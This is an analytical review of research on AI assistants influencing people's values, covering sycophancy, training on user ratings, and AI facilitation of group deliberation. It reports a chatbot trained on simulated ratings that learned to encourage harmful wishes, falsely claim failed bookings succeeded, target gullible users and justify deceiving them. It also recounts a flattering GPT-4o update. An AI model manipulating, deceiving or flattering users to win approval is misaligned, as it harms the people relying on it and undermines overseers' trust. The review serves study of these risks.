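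Suppose an assistant's goal is to serve the baseline, meaning the conclusion an assembly's members would have reached without it. The assistant then has no reason to convert anyone. It also has no reason to help anyone think, since nothing members learn from it can change the goal. If they would never have found out how battery hens live, the assistant must keep serving the views they would have held without knowing. The organisers could base the goal on a better process, such as accurate briefings given in random order by a source the assistant doesn't control. They would then have to specify that process in advance, and the assistant would have to estimate what members would conclude unless somebody ran it.

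The main obstacle is having to specify so much beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. People who reflect on their values constantly modify the process. They decide that the question was badly put, that they should have heard from nurses as well as surgeons, or that they trust one kind of argument less than before. A reflection that met the condition strictly would have to rule out such changes, or at least keep the assistant out of them. The researchers suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to change, which seems a more realistic aim for an assembly.

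### The case against freezing values

The first envelope is the easiest to build, because the assistant can't change a record of what people said before it arrived. But the people themselves can't change that record either. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that holding people to such a record can do serious harm, even if the record was accurate.

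Part of their case comes from philosophy. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what people value in ways they can't foresee, and an assistant that always directs people back to their present values could keep them from having such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. On this view, an assistant that serves only a record of someone's past preferences gives all the weight to their past values.

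Pettigrew's proposal is about how people should make their own choices, and it has a problem if an assistant can choose which future self a person becomes. In the assembly of one hundred, suppose the score gives weight *w* to members' final views and the rest to their initial views. The shift then raises the score by 0.09 × *w*. If both sets of views count equally, the assistant gains 0.045, the same as it did in real time over two periods. The assistant has some reason to cause the shift whenever *w* is above zero.

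The rest of the case is a mathematical model. Tomašev and colleagues represent a person's values as a point, *V*, and her assistant's record of them as another point, *M*. A third point, *E*, represents the values that would suit current social conditions best, and it moves as conditions change. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the equations are

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

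change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how quickly the person learns from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record of her values. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that record, so a high α doesn't necessarily mean the assistant is well aligned.

If *E* moves at a steady speed, the person ends up following it at a constant distance, (α + λ) / (λ*w*) steps behind. With the simulations' default settings (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull on her. If α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. The researchers prove that in this model the combined error of person and assistant always increases with α.

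She might not notice, because the assistant's record is only 10 steps behind her own values, however strongly it pulls. As long as the assistant agrees with her, she has every reason to trust it, which the paper calls a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people whose assistants pulled weakly adapted quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted and kept using them heavily.

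In another version of the model, social conditions partly follow what people already value, as when a legislature responds to public opinion. The delay then slows change in society as well as in the individual, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from conditions, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even when the assistant has no pull. With the default pull, the speed falls from half to a third.

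These results come from equations and simulations that involved no real people. They also depend on the assumptions that there is a best set of values for the time and that the person is already moving towards it. If a society were becoming crueller, *E* might represent values that suit a cruel society, and somebody who lagged behind would be a better person for it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not prescribing ethics and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. So the model supports the conditional claim that if people's values are improving, an assistant that holds them to an old record delays the improvement.

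The suggested remedies are to update the record faster and to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the person's values are far from *E*. Faster updating helps in the model. With λ at 0.5 and the default pull, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24. But the assistant in the model only pulls people towards their own past values, never towards views that are easier to satisfy, so the model leaves out the danger that made the initial objective attractive. An assistant that quickly adopted whatever people now valued would also quickly adopt preferences it had induced. And to weaken its pull at the right moments, the assistant would need to know *E*, so the designers would again have to decide which values were correct.

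## What do language models learn when they are trained on users' approval?

An assistant needs a steady supply of information about people's values to keep its record of them up to date. The cheapest source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chatbots show beside their replies, because companies have to pay professional raters but not users.

Worries about training on such ratings often run three claims together:

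- People like chatbots that agree with them.
- Training on people's ratings makes chatbots agree with them more.
- The same training teaches chatbots to change people so that they give higher ratings.

Only the last describes what happened in the assembly of one hundred, where the assistant gained approval by moving members from X to Y. The other two concern sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot will probably encourage you whether you ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

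### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on what a language model learns from users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and seldom behaved badly. In each round, the chatbot talked for one or two turns with users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on those ratings, then repeated the process with the retrained chatbot.

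| Setting | What raised ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it, because simulated users enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
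| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot supported what people already wanted or believed. When it claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, it manipulated them by deception. In the other cases it changed what people wanted or did. After failing to book a flight, for example, it might ask whether the user was sure about visiting New York in such weather. This resembles Elster's example of the fox that persuaded itself the grapes were sour, except that here the chatbot persuades the user.

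Williams and colleagues next made most of the therapy users sensible enough to dislike harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when those users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

A hypothetical example shows how such a small minority can matter. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other two approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice has an average approval of 78.8%. If it gives harmful encouragement to only those two, the average rises to 80.2%. A company might overlook a gain of 1.4 percentage points, but approval in conversations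 with those two users rises by 70 points, and the training data consist of individual conversations.

A model usually has little information about the individual paid raters who judge its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant that spent several weekends with an assembly would have much more information about each member.

### Remedies that partly worked

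Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour in any case, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were gullible.

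They also had a language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Users would discover a false booking at the airport at the latest, whereas someone talked out of a trip may never suspect anything.

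Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have revealed the problem. When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It sometimes also wrote that it was willing to deceive users for their own good. This written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so readers can't tell from it whether the chatbot "intended" anything.

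The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers deliberately made the feedback exploitable. They acknowledge that the advice setting, where harmful choices lead to good experiences, is unrealistic. The main model was small, although the same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow influence over months or years. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but real data are needed to establish how large that fraction is and how easily a chatbot could recognise those users.

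### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to memory and fresher data with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user ratings can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the sycophancy.

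A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings could be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score the frank reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. These figures are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

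Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release. It released the update because of the users' response, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

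OpenAI's update is good evidence that training on ratings can make a real product more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without them.

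A few days earlier, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also reward a model for slowly changing what satisfies people, which is the risk Carroll and colleagues saw in longer horizons.

### How users rate moral verdicts

The GPT-4o episode reveals little about what people said to the chatbot or how they rated its answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers didn't have to read users' messages.

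The researchers looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, this meant conversations in which users handed moral questions over to the chatbot. In a mild case, someone occasionally asks for its opinion but still makes their own judgement. In a severe case, they systematically rely on it to decide what is right. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe cases and about 1 in 70 are mild. A service with 100 million conversations a day would therefore have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

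Users usually asked for these verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely objected when Claude answered confidently. Anthropic concludes that these users "are not being passively manipulated". That seems fair, though people who ask for a verdict can still get a bad one. An assembly member who asked the assistant which side was right would also be inviting its influence.

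The researchers mostly measured the risk of harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand. They counted actual harm only when the user said something that revealed it, such as expressing regret about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. This method could miss users who didn't regret a change in their values, or who regretted it but didn't tell the chatbot.

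Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting values, beliefs or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those with signs that value judgements had actually been distorted scored below average, as did those where the user seemed to have acted against their own values. This is partly because the signs often included regret, which naturally goes with a poor rating. However, users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings.

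Ratings can therefore penalise harm that users notice while rewarding harm that they don't. The data don't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people leaving ratings had changed.

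Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's preference training would encourage replies that take over the user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. Raw user ratings may therefore favour such replies more than a developer's reward model does, although this one didn't reliably discourage them either. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined over successive versions of Claude. So training on human feedback needn't make each new model more sycophantic if developers also use other signals and test for sycophancy.

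### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

Controlled experiments give better evidence about why people approve of a chatbot, because researchers can vary how agreeable it is. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of internet forum disputes in which the forum's members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

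In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a franker chatbot. After eight turns, those who had used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had used the franker one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts.

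People who used the sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. The effects on judgement were similar whether people believed the advice came from an AI or a person, so labelling a chatbot as AI may offer little protection. These effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective.

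These results show that a sycophantic chatbot and a frank one leave people with different views. They don't show how much each chatbot contributed to the difference, since the frank one might have made people less sure of themselves while the sycophantic one had little effect.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues describe three experiments with 3,285 people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the topics included gun control, abortion and immigration. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them did the opposite. People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were highly biased.

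There is therefore good evidence that people like agreement, from experiments and, more loosely, from ratings of a real product. But most of this evidence concerns reactions during or just after a conversation. It doesn't show that people would choose constant agreement if they could see its effects on them, and some of the regretful Claude users presumably wouldn't.

### Does training teach chatbots to change people?

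In Rathje and colleagues' study, people enjoyed being validated, but the one-sided selection of facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. This suggests that although Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves and rated the chatbot more highly, their added certainty was not what earned it the higher ratings. If Rathje and colleagues' finding holds more widely, training on ratings would teach a chatbot to validate people, and would harden their attitudes mainly as a side effect when validation came with one-sided facts.

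The simulations by Williams and colleagues remain the best evidence that a language model can learn to influence people in order to get better ratings. In two of the four settings, the chatbot influenced what users decided to do, and this improved its ratings. The researchers had written the rules that linked those decisions to higher ratings, so the results don't tell us how often real conversations offer such an opportunity. They do show that a model trained with ordinary methods can find one where it exists, which was uncertain because the incentive could have been hidden in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

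Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Neither the OpenAI episode nor the Claude data shows a chatbot learning to go further and change what people value so that they approve of later answers.

To test whether a chatbot learns to change users' views in ways that raise its ratings, a company could train two versions for repeated conversations with the same people. One would learn from ratings as usual. The other would learn from ratings by people who hadn't seen its earlier replies, so it couldn't gain by changing its raters' views. If the first version moved users' views further, and in directions that led to higher ratings, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to do this. If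 both versions moved users equally, the influence would probably be a by-product of something else.

### Why flattery entrenches views

Flattery strengthens whatever view each person starts with, so unlike moving people from X to Y, it doesn't push them all in one direction.

Suppose an assembly member is 60% confident in X and asks the assistant whether she is right. She assumes it would say yes 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement should then double the odds she gives to X, from 1.5 to 3, which raises her confidence to 75%. If it agrees twice more and she treats each answer as fresh evidence, she reaches 92%. But if the assistant agrees with everyone, its answers are not evidence about X, and she should have stayed at 60%. The same three answers would take a member who began 60% confident in Y to 92%.

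United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even an ideally rational user can spiral into false confidence with a sycophantic AI. The user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms.

Flattery can also win more approval than conversion. In the assembly of one hundred, converting 30 members raised average approval to 0.81. If the assistant instead told every member privately that they were right, and 95% of them approved, average approval would be 0.95 and no one would have changed their mind. An organiser who compared votes before and after would find the same 60–40 split and might conclude that the assistant had no influence. But suppose that ten X-holders would have changed their minds if they had reflected without the assistant. The split would then have been 50–50, so the assistant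 steered the outcome by preserving the majority for X.

A penalty for changing people's preferences wouldn't catch flattery if it measured change from their initial views, and it might even favour the flatterer over an honest assistant that gave members reasons to reconsider. Flattery could also distort what developers record afterwards, because members would hold their views more firmly and that might look like the result of careful thought. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, where a minority's firm wish can outweigh a majority's muddled preference, a flatterer could change the outcome without anyone switching sides.

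All the evidence on flattery here concerns one person talking to one chatbot. In an assembly, the assistant would also write briefings and summaries that everyone reads. In those, it couldn't tell one side that it was right without telling the other that it was wrong. To win more approval for a shared text, it would have to make the text better or fairer to both sides, make it vague enough for both to accept, or change some members' views.

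## Does AI assistance change what people conclude when they deliberate?

The Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind, writes this kind of shared text for groups that disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

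### A machine that drafts common ground

The machine usually works with groups of five. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process then has five steps:

1. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
2. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
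3. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Its voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win.
4. The members rank a set of drafts selected in this way, and each privately criticises the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.

The members don't talk to one another, so they learn about each other's views only through the machine. DeepMind trained it on participants' ratings, so it learned to write what people endorse, whatever their reasons.

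To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training, though they weren't professionals, and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, which affected the ratings, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

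The machine also changed what people thought. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group split four to one scores 60. After three rounds of discussion, agreement had risen by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. This comparison suggests the machine clearly influenced people's conclusions in the mediated groups. But it may not matter much that the mediator was a machine, because in an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the group had preferred the human mediator's statement.

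Views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The larger side grew in 29–32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20–26%. Yet the machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 0.36, slightly more than their average 29% share of the groups. Readers can therefore move in a different direction from the slant of the text they read, which makes it harder to test whether the machine's own bias explains a change of opinion.

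### Could the machine's bias explain the shift?

Tessler and colleagues attempted such a test in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to match the UK population. The assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. There was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, and opinion on Brexit didn't move.

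For each group, Tessler and colleagues counted how many of the machine's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. If the machine's bias had caused the shifts, groups that saw more of these statements should have moved further towards agreeing. The estimated link was in that direction, but it wasn't statistically significant (0.11, standard error 0.07, *P* = 0.152). They conclude that the shifts weren't due to bias in the AI.

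That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. An estimate of 0.11 with that much uncertainty is compatible with no effect or with an effect about twice as large as the estimate. The test also compares groups with each other, so it could miss a bias that affected all of them equally, such as the shared lean that would result if an assistant opened every briefing in Ruth's assembly with argument P.

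The researchers also measured only how far each statement leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing. A statement about prisons could lean neither way and still lead members to think about cost rather than victims. To find out whether the machine caused the shifts, the researchers would have needed some groups to discuss the same nine questions without it, because people might move towards favouring shorter prison sentences whenever they think about the subject for an hour.

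*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that high rankings show the machine can find wording that people accept, but not that people reasoned their way to common ground. Flechtner says the result fits both explanations, not that it is wrong.

To tell them apart, he suggests the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in citizens' assemblies. Members rate a list of considerations, such as "prison protects the public", and rank several policies. For each pair of members, let *c* be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *p* the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is

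1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs).

Suppose two members give similar weight to the considerations (*c* = 0.8) but rank the policies differently (*p* = 0.2). Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion brings their agreement on the policies closer to their agreement on the considerations (*p* = 0.7), the score rises to 0.8. Two members who disagree about everything can score 1 if they disagree about the policies as much as about the considerations. There is no obvious reason why a machine that only found vaguer wording would raise this score. But the index can't detect steering by itself, since a group could score high because an assistant gave all its members the same slanted reasons and a matching conclusion.

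### Dividing money among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, compared groups that had an AI facilitator with groups that had none. They asked groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine real charities. They count 879 participants, but only 846 different people took part because a few did so twice.

In each of three rounds, members saw three of the charities and privately proposed how to split the money. They then discussed the split for five minutes by text chat, and each entered a final answer. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

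One study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitator designs against having no facilitator. The "summarization" design mainly recapped what members had said. The "principles" design watched for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions when it detected them.

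Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median agreement score after discussion was already 100 out of 100. Both did change how the money was divided. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the principles facilitator. The 5.5-point drop is about a sixth of the 33.3% that each charity in a round would get from an equal split.

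| | No facilitator | Summarization | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the Global Fund for Women | Baseline | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from members per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

The last row gives the variance in the number of messages the three members sent, so a lower number means more equal participation. The differences between conditions are small.

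The analysis of shares was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't designed the study to test for changes in shares. With nine charities and two designs, they could make 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had *p*-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. Even so, somebody should repeat the experiment with this prediction fixed in advance.

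Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators did this through anchoring, in which a number pulls people's later estimates towards it. In the transcripts, facilitators often restated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and a proposal may carry extra weight when a neutral-looking facilitator has just repeated it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal would give a charity 40%, 35% and 10%, which averages 28.3%. The facilitator restates Cal's proposal, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards 10%. Ana is now at 34%, Ben at 30% and Cal still at 10%, so the average has fallen to 24.7%. If the facilitator had restated the average instead, and everyone had moved a fifth of the way towards that, they would have ended at 37.7%, 33.7% and 13.7%, and the average would still be 28.3%.

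The gaps between the three members are the same with both facilitators, so someone who measured only how closely the members agreed would miss that the charity lost 3.7 points with one facilitator and none with the other.

For a charity to lose money across many groups, the unusual proposals that facilitators repeated would have to be mostly low. This may have happened, since the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's views varied more. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from transcripts. They could test it by having the facilitator restate the lowest proposal in some groups, the highest in others and the average in the rest.

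Most people preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The evidence that people felt more included comes from their written reasons for their preference, but their ratings of how heard they felt in each round were about the same with and without a facilitator.

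People who cared more about how the money was divided were more likely to want a facilitator, so people reflecting on their deepest values might welcome one too. A developer who chose the facilitator that users preferred could easily pick one that shifted the group's conclusions, because neither the users' ratings nor the agreement score would show the shift.

The experiment used five-minute chats about charities between people who mostly agreed, and the AI facilitators followed fairly simple instructions. No group had a human facilitator, so the experiment can't show whether one would have shifted the money less. It also doesn't show that the groups without a facilitator divided the money better.

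Researchers can check whether an assistant's influence improves people's conclusions when the question has a correct answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups had to select the right candidate. Of the 46 groups that decided on their own, 15 chose correctly (32.6%). With a language model as facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), both when it worked with members individually and when it worked with the group as a whole. Leaving these groups' conclusions unchanged would have served them worse. Researchers can't make the same check for a question like how to share out donated kidneys unless they already know which answer is right.

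### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Researchers can compare an assistant's influence with that of a process people already trust, instead of checking against a correct answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then take the survey again. The change in their answers is supposed to indicate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

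Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, climate policy and voting. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals with the model for about ten minutes, while the others talked to it about travel.

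About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This link was statistically significant for both the proposals about chatbots and the others, but it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although people rated some as much more enjoyable or convincing than others.

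The main difference was in political division. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the survey's scale in the polls, but widened by 0.03 points, effectively no change, after the chatbot conversations. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that chatbots may flatter people more than political opponents do, but didn't test this.

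Both results can hold at once because an average doesn't show who moved. Suppose Republicans start at 4 out of 10 on some proposal and Democrats at 8. After a poll, Republicans are at 6 and Democrats are still at 8, so the average has risen from 6 to 7 and the gap has halved. After talking to a chatbot instead, Republicans are at 5 and Democrats at 9, so the average has risen by the same amount but the gap is unchanged.

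A shift in the same direction doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons, either. Citizens in a poll might come to support wind power because an engineer answered their worries about reliability, while chatbot users might support it because the chatbot falsely told them that most of their neighbours did. Both groups would move the same way, so the chatbot would look as good as the poll on this measure. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

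Participants in a deliberative poll get briefings, experts and discussion together, so researchers find it hard to say how much each one changes people's views. Someone also has to choose what goes into the briefings, and a chatbot could sometimes do better than a poll, for example by giving people a relevant fact that the briefings left out. If a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from a poll, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot misled anyone.

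### Panels without people

Leike's proposal would replace most of the people with language models that imitate them. Flechtner studied how such models deliberate with one another, using 1,320 simulated discussions on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. Each discussion was among five copies or varieties of current models. For comparison, the models answered the same surveys without any discussion in another 660 runs.

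The models sounded like good deliberators, averaging 2.94 on a four-point scale for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But deliberating raised their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index by only about 0.029, even when their instructions spelled out what good deliberation involves, compared with 0.099 for real assemblies. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on ethically contested topics such as begging in Uppsala.

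The models also disagreed much less to begin with. Flechtner found that the average distance between members' survey answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for models. People moved closer together as they deliberated, while the models moved slightly apart. The models rarely defended incompatible positions, and when they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating different parts of a shared view.

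Giving the models different characters didn't solve this. In a small pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner based the characters on groups of real participants with similar views. The models then began further apart than people do, at 27.7, but their scores on the index didn't improve. In human assemblies, members' policy rankings converged more than their views on the underlying considerations. The models converged only on the considerations, and their disagreement about policy stayed the same. Flechtner concludes that language models can support people's reasoning but shouldn't count as deliberators themselves.

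Leike's panels might do better because he would train a model on recordings of each participant, which gives it far more to imitate than a short description does. But Flechtner's results suggest checking, before anyone relies on such a panel, whether it starts with less disagreement than the people it represents and whether its opinions change differently. If either is true, its verdict isn't a reliable substitute for theirs.

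The order in which simulated panellists speak may also matter. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 1,000 disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When pairs of models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 revised at most 3.1% of its verdicts, while Claude and Gemini revised between 28% and 41%. But when the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both conformed strongly to what others had said. A developer could rerun each simulated debate with the speakers in a different order and discard any verdicts that changed.

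### People steer one another too

One might object that none of this is unique to AI, because people influence each other whenever they talk, and group discussions are subject to distortion even without an assistant.

Research on group polarisation supports the objection. When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up more extreme in that direction. Xia, Wang and colleagues summarise two explanations in *Consensus or Diversity?*. Members may adjust their views to fit what the group seems to favour. They may also hear a lopsided set of arguments. If three of four members oppose a wind farm and each knows two different arguments for their own side, the group will hear six arguments against it and two for it.

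The effect isn't universal. Fishkin and his colleagues have found that deliberative polls can reduce division over complex policies, perhaps because participants meet people who disagree with them and hear from experts on several sides. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion made their choices more moderate, contrary to theories that like-minded groups become more extreme. Organisers therefore have to run some groups without an assistant, because they can't assume which way a group would have moved on its own.

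Human moderators can influence a group's decision too. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) had 107 students discuss their course's writing and exam requirements in small groups and then vote. Randomly chosen moderators made a few remarks in favour of one option, while the others stayed neutral. The remarks substantially affected the vote. Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups with influence over moderators might be able to hijack a decision.

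The objection therefore refutes the claim that AI would bring influence into a process that was otherwise free of it. It doesn't show that AI's influence is harmless, or that it's no greater than a person's. If human discussion already pushes a group in some direction, an assistant might weaken or strengthen that push, depending on what its designers ask it to do.

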